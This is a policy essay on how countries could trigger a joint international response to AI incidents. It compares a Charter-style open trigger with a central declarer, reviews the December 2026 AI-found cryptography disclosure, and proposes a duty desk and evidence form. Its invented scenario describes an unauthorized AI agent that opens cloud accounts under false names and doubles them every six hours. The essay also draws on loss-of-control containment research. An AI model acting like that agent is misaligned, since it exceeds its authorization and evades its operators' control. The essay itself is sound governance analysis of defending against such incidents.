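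An AI emergency might not look like one at first. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby imagines failed card payments and ambulances sent to the wrong addresses, which would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. If officials first had to prove that AI was responsible, they might lose the time when help was most useful. Gomez and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping uncertain cases open. According to AllMind's summary of Truby's article, its proposals include agreed triggers, compatible reporting systems and a global coordinator linked to the UN.

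### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They have not published the dates of the discoveries.

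The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse told journalists on December 3. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, but directed journalists to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for questions about who had made it.

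On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, publicly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information secret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit quickly.

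The practical advice was clearer. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies urged organizations to move faster to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses do not affect (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, December 3, 2026). The NCSC pointed British organizations to its existing timetable for the change.

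The source of the warning was still unclear. On November 30, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, and it was uncertain whether the NSA was referring to that work. Whitehouse said the NSA was not. The companies identified themselves as the source two days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

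*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would speak to the public in an AI emergency. In this case, several agencies and two companies spoke, and nobody was responsible for making their messages consistent.

The private warnings seem to have worked fairly well. The companies reported a danger before anyone was known to have exploited it, and at least one other government received a confidential warning. But this depended largely on the companies' choices, since a weakness found in testing that has harmed nobody does not appear to count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act or a critical safety incident under SB 53.

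It also made the US government an informal gatekeeper. Britain learned of the discovery as a close intelligence partner. Other governments may also have received private warnings, but no public record shows which ones, and the rest would have learned from the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. A company elsewhere that found the same weaknesses would have had no common international office to tell.

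Secrecy was justified because a detailed public warning could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The Charter rarely faces this problem, because telling satellite operators about a flood doesn't make the flood worse. An international channel for AI would need a confidential stage, like the one in the health regulations, and rules on which governments to tell during it.

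Gomez and colleagues' flowchart would probably lead to an alert here. The weaknesses met none of the conditions for immediate escalation and had caused no known harm, but they were a hazard to many countries. An assessor who thought those countries needed a coordinated warning might escalate instead.

### What no existing channel provides

Suppose a hospital network in Kenya finds that an AI agent run from another country is disrupting its records, and the Kenyan government can't stop it. Officials could contact the company behind the agent, if they could identify it, or ask the American or European authorities for help. But there is no international duty desk for AI incidents, no deadline for a reply and no team of specialists on standby. Kenya could not use the US–China channel. And while UNOSAT can activate a response on a country's behalf for a flood, no UN body has a standing right to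 do so for an AI incident.

No international body receives incident reports from all the major developers. If the same fault appeared in American, Chinese and European models, officials in each place might see only part of the pattern. They also have no common definition of an AI emergency, and no one has the authority to declare one for them all.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. According to his office, it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure rules could improve notification, but governments would still have to decide who could start a joint response and who would provide it. Many governments would also have no direct part in the negotiations, because the G20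 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union.

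## Would distributed triggering suit a polycentric AI regime?

Distributed triggering would probably work for requests for help with an AI incident, such as a call for specialists to trace an attack. Using it for orders to shut systems down would be much riskier. No government has tested either use in an AI emergency, so the comparison with the Charter, the scenario and the proposed rules below are original analysis, except where a source is cited.

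### Why let many bodies raise the alarm?

If many bodies could trigger a response, no single official could block a call for help. An official in charge of AI emergencies would face pressure from the United States and China, home to the leading developers, much as WHO officials worried about angering governments over Ebola in 2014. With dozens of authorized bodies, a government that wanted to keep an incident quiet would have to persuade every one that knew about it not to call for help.

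An open trigger removes only the veto over starting a response. A cloud company could still withhold its records, and a government could still keep foreign specialists out. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed veto points make a governance system harder to manipulate from the center. This supports spreading out the power to refuse rather than the power to start. Having many vetoes may also make it hard for the system to act at all, so they are more useful for blocking a shutdown order than for blocking a request for help.

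People close to an incident also tend to notice it first. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. As Wilkinson and colleagues recount, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. No international institution had jurisdiction over the attack, and those responding did not wait for one. But WannaCry had an unusually simple fix, and Britain centralized its response to cyber crises afterward.

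A local agency may understand the damage but be unable to stop it. Gomez and colleagues describe countries that lack the expertise to investigate an advanced model or the legal power to make a foreign developer correct it. Such a country knows enough to ask for help, even if it sees only part of the problem. Someone would still have to compare reports from different countries to find a shared cause.

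Governments could also set up a network of triggers without first agreeing on a world authority for AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and suggests that a polycentric arrangement may suit the field better anyway. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes starting within one country, between allies such as the United States and Britain, or among a group of AI companies. Their procedures would only need to be compatible enough to connect later. Mengesha would rather start with an imperfect arrangement than wait for a perfect one, because institutions need practice to learn.

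But a network that starts small may stay small. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. The Charter took 12 years to give disaster agencies in every country direct access. An AI network of wealthy allies might take just as long to include the countries least able to cope alone, unless it accepted proxy requests from the beginning.

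### Why give the decision to one office?

A declarer with a mandate from nearly every government could claim to represent more than a group of allies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) proposes a UN-centered platform for AI safety. The paper's co-leads came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, and its writing group came from Chinese institutions. Under the proposal, a General Assembly mandate would make the platform legitimate and representative, and conventions could gradually create obligations for states. Emergency arrangements would draw on the International Health Regulations. Such a platform would be well suited to host a central declarer.

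But a broad mandate does not guarantee quick decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues found that concentrated authority sped up the response to the 2008 financial crisis, because central banks and finance ministries could bypass the usual vetoes. They argue that responses fragment or stall when people dispute an authority's legitimacy. They doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to deal with AI, and warn that its search for consensus can weaken agreements.

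Some measures also need much more legitimacy than others. A government hardly needs the General Assembly's permission to let a foreign specialist read its server logs, but an order from abroad to close a data center would need far stronger authority. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction for discussions of risk, where experts handle routine matters and senior government leaders join them for the most sensitive ones.

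One office could also apply the same standard to every incident and give the public a single account. Klein and Patrick warn that when institutions overlap, countries dissatisfied with one body can go to another or create a rival. The conflicting statements about cryptography in December 2026 showed how confusing multiple official accounts can be. But many callers can share one desk, as they do under the Charter, and members could let that desk coordinate public statements. A central declarer can also be inconsistent. The criteria for a humanitarian scale-up, for example, let the Emergency Relief Coordinator treat similar crises differently.

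Participants may care less about who decides than about knowing what the others will do. Mengesha cites experimental climate games in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would tell a public authority what they would do in specified scenarios, what would prompt them to act, and what resources they would commit.

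Such a registry could provide some of the predictability of a central declarer without giving one office the decision. Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Drills would expose some of these plans, and the proposal includes financial penalties for failing to act on a declared trigger.

The need to ration help is a stronger argument for central control in AI emergencies than in satellite mapping, because AI specialists, like humanitarian coordinators, can't be in two countries at once. If five countries called in the same week, somebody would have to set priorities, but an officer could do this after the trigger, as the Charter's on-call officer does when choosing satellites. Each caller would get a quick first response, and the officer would then decide how much more help to send. This brings back some central judgment,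 but the officer could not leave a valid call unanswered.

A central declarer might also stop a government from raising false alarms to disrupt a competitor. That protection depends on the declarer's independence, since a captured declarer could suppress everyone's alarms. Bad-faith requests for help would usually do less harm than bad-faith shutdowns, but a government might still request an investigation to learn how a rival's AI system works, or make repeated calls to keep the specialists busy.

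### Where the comparison with disasters breaks down

An AI incident is easier to hide than a flood. It may look like an ordinary software failure, and the company or government involved may conceal it or dispute its cause. Fewer outsiders can notice it, so each additional authorized user adds less to the chance of detection. False alarms also take longer to clear up. A satellite image can often show within days whether a valley is under water, but investigators might need weeks to establish whether an AI agent caused an outage. An open trigger for AI would therefore have to accept reasonable suspicion as grounds for activation, and the specialists would have to start by testing that suspicion.

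The Charter's help usually goes to the country that has suffered the disaster. Its founding text, the *Charter On Cooperation To Achieve The Coordinated Use Of Space Facilities* (2000), defines "crisis victims" as any state or community for whose benefit a request is made. Nobody has to accept blame for an earthquake before the Charter can be activated. An AI alarm, however, may imply that a company released an unsafe system or that another state launched an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that disputes over the origin of Covid-19 and who was to blame undermined cooperation during the pandemic.

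An AI mechanism could reduce this problem by letting countries request help for their own systems without naming a culprit. Proxies could make the same kind of request for a country that asked them to. Investigators could consider responsibility later. Some requests would still imply an accusation, though, because tracing an incident often requires records from the country where the servers are.

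Unlike photographing a town, suspending an AI system might prevent a hospital from scheduling operations, possibly in a different country from the agency that raised the alarm. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that more severe containment measures need authorization at higher levels. These measures range from isolating one system to shutting down power or other critical infrastructure. Containing an incident across borders would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophic loss of control, but the case for requiring more authorization as the potential harm grows also applies to smaller incidents.

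The Charter also depends on companies, but several satellites can photograph the same flood. An AI system's developer or host may have the only records of what the system did. That company may also be suspected of causing the incident, unlike a satellite operator after a flood. An authorized user could trigger an investigation and then find that it depended on the company under suspicion. Companies would have to agree beforehand to preserve and share certain records, or governments would have to require it.

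The Charter's exclusion of armed conflict would be hard to copy for AI. After a cyber incident, officials may not know for months whether a foreign state, a criminal or a malfunction caused it. Investigators formally linked WannaCry to a North Korean group only after the emergency was over. If an AI mechanism excluded hostile acts, callers would have to establish whether an incident was hostile before they could get help.

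It could instead limit the type of help. Specialists could protect and restore civilian systems, while governments handled public accusations and any retaliation. The Charter is a partial precedent because it can map a flood in a war zone without covering the war. States might still be reluctant to show a multinational team how an attacker had entered their networks.

### One incident under four designs

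Suppose the cybersecurity agency of Mauritius finds an intruder in the country's customs system. Judging by the logs, it appears to be an AI agent operating without authorization on cloud services in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. It opens accounts under false names, and the number of accounts seems to double every six hours. At that rate, 10 accounts would become 160 after one day and 2,560 after two. The activity could also be innocent, since the Mauritian finance ministry may have hired a security company to test the customs system and forgotten to tell the agency.

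This scenario is invented, and the table gives the likely results under four possible rules.

| Design | Who acts? | Who can refuse? | What follows? | How might it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one body triggers everything | Mauritius | Nobody, if the request is valid | Specialists investigate and cloud companies suspend the accounts | A mistaken or malicious call cuts off innocent users |
| Two bodies must agree | Mauritius and a second agency | Potential second agencies, by not confirming | The same response, after confirmation | No other agency has evidence or wants to confirm |
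| Central declarer | The declarer, after a report from Mauritius | The declarer | One coordinated response | Consultation or politics delays the decision |
| Open assistance, separate decision on restrictions | Mauritius requests help, and host governments decide on restrictions | Each helper can decline, and each host can refuse restrictions in its territory | Specialists investigate while the hosts decide | One host refuses, and the agent continues there |

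If Mauritius could trigger everything alone, the companies might suspend the accounts before the agent had doubled in number more than once or twice. If the intruder turned out to be the security test, a suspension limited to those accounts would do little harm. But the agency might identify the agent by network addresses it shares with a hospital or a bank, and those customers could lose service too. The Irish, Singaporean and Brazilian governments would have no say. Few countries would join a scheme that let any foreign agency switch off services in their territory, so this design might collapse before its first emergency.

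With two-party confirmation, Singapore's agency could inspect the servers there and reach its own conclusion. A second opinion based on separate evidence would greatly reduce the risk of a mistake. But Singapore might hesitate to confirm a problem at a company it hosts, and other countries might have seen nothing because the agent had attacked only Mauritius. If another agency relied on the Mauritian logs, its confirmation would add little. A friendly government might also confirm as a favor. Waiting for confirmation would delay even the specialists, although sending them would harm nobody.

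A central declarer could contact all three host governments, compare similar reports from elsewhere and perhaps discover the security test. If the decision took 48 hours, the time the rules allow for a humanitarian scale-up, the agent could have 2,560 accounts. A declarer with a duty officer might act much faster. But a declaration would not by itself give anyone the legal power to suspend accounts in three countries. The host governments would have to grant that power in advance or act on the declaration themselves.

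Under the split design, Mauritius calls a duty desk, which asks specialists to examine the logs. The desk also alerts contacts in the three host countries and asks the cloud companies to preserve their records. If a call to the finance ministry reveals the test, the desk closes the case and little is lost. If the agent is real, the specialists send their findings to the three governments, and each decides under its own law whether to order a suspension. Cloud companies might act sooner, because they can generally suspend customers who break their terms of service.

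Separating the decisions would not keep assistance and restrictions completely separate. A nervous cloud company could respond to an alert by cutting off every customer who resembled the suspect, much as governments can respond to a health emergency with travel bans that WHO has not recommended. If Ireland and Singapore suspended the accounts but Brazil did not, the agent could keep operating from Brazil. The three governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a deadline for answering such requests and on what evidence would justify a short suspension.

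A separate decision could also come too late. For accidents that develop faster than people can respond, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that operators install beforehand and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge. A cloud company could similarly freeze a few suspicious new accounts for several hours without waiting for a government. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic stops are generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could do enormous damage.

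The split design does best in this scenario, because Mauritius gets help as soon as it would under the any-one rule but cannot shut down services abroad. But if the agent spread widely before the three governments could confer, the any-one rule might contain it better. If a dozen countries asked for help at the same time, a central declarer might allocate specialists better.

### What an open trigger would need

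The split design would need vetted users, a short evidence form, a duty desk, protection for confidential data, automatic expiry and a review of misuse. The time limits and penalties suggested below are illustrative and untested.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' ability to respond to AI incidents. Its criteria include an emergency plan that covers AI, clear coordination between agencies, exercises held since 2024, and reviews after incidents. These would make a useful checklist for authorized users, but requiring them for entry would shut out many of the countries that most needed help. An agency could join after naming a contact available at all hours, completing some training and passing a simulated activation, then work on the rest of the checklist later. A UN office or regional center could make requests on behalf of countries without an authorized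 user.

Companies, researchers and members of the public should be able to report incidents to the desk or to any authorized user, including a foreign one. Otherwise, a national agency could suppress a report that embarrassed its government. These reports would be notifications, and an authorized user would still have to decide whether to trigger a response.

The evidence form should ask for facts that an engineer can supply in the middle of the night:

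- what happened, when, and which systems it affected
- why the caller suspects that AI is involved
- whether anyone has tried to stop the system, and what happened
- what help the caller needs
- which information is confidential

The form should not ask who is to blame or require proof that AI caused the incident. Gomez and colleagues separate the questions an assessor asks from the level of harm that justifies escalation, so countries with different attitudes to risk can use the same criteria. A common form could make the same separation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes matters that need international coordination from those that benefit from diversity. For an AI trigger, countries would need to share the form and contact points, but each could keep its own rules for suspending a system.

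The desk could work like the Charter's, checking callers and forms at any hour without judging how severe the emergency is. Participating countries could take turns staffing it. The international network of AI safety and security institutes could supply the specialists, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose. They also suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border incidents. The same office could make requests on behalf of countries outside the network.

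A desk would be little use without people who had already promised to help. Under the Charter's founding text, members are to study recent crises and write scenarios for how they would coordinate in each type of disaster. Mengesha's registry could serve the same purpose for AI. Funding would probably be harder than for the Charter, because somebody would have to pay AI specialists to be on call.

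The desk should collect no more sensitive information than it needs. Under the tiered access that Mengesha recommends, a host government might see the suspicious server addresses while other members learned only that an incident was happening. Where competition makes companies reluctant to share data, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymized or combined reports as a temporary substitute. Specialists should also be able to start work without a copy of a model's weights, partly because China is unlikely to accept outside access to them. Users would have to promise to use the information only for the response, as Charter users do.

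Legal protection could encourage companies to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues discuss the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An AI mechanism could adopt this principle without giving companies immunity for what investigators later find.

Assistance could end automatically after two weeks unless the caller gave a reason to continue. Several humanitarian scale-ups outlasted their time limits, so the desk should publish each extension and the reason for it. Restrictions could expire after three days unless the government responsible renewed them. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating a threat can bring back the original danger, so the government should decide whether to renew them before the deadline, using a technical report on whether the agent is still active. In a catastrophe, it might have to keep renewing the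 restrictions until specialists could confirm that the threat had gone.

People independent of the caller, the desk and the companies involved should review every activation. They should publish the number of false alarms, which the Charter does not do, and look for serious incidents that nobody reported. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty. Gomez and colleagues point to civil aviation, where international rules separate accident investigation from blame so that people can learn from failures. An agency that knowingly raised a false alarm could lose the right to trigger alone for a year. It could still request help if a second authorized user supported the request, so that its past dishonesty would not leave the country's people unprotected in a real emergency.
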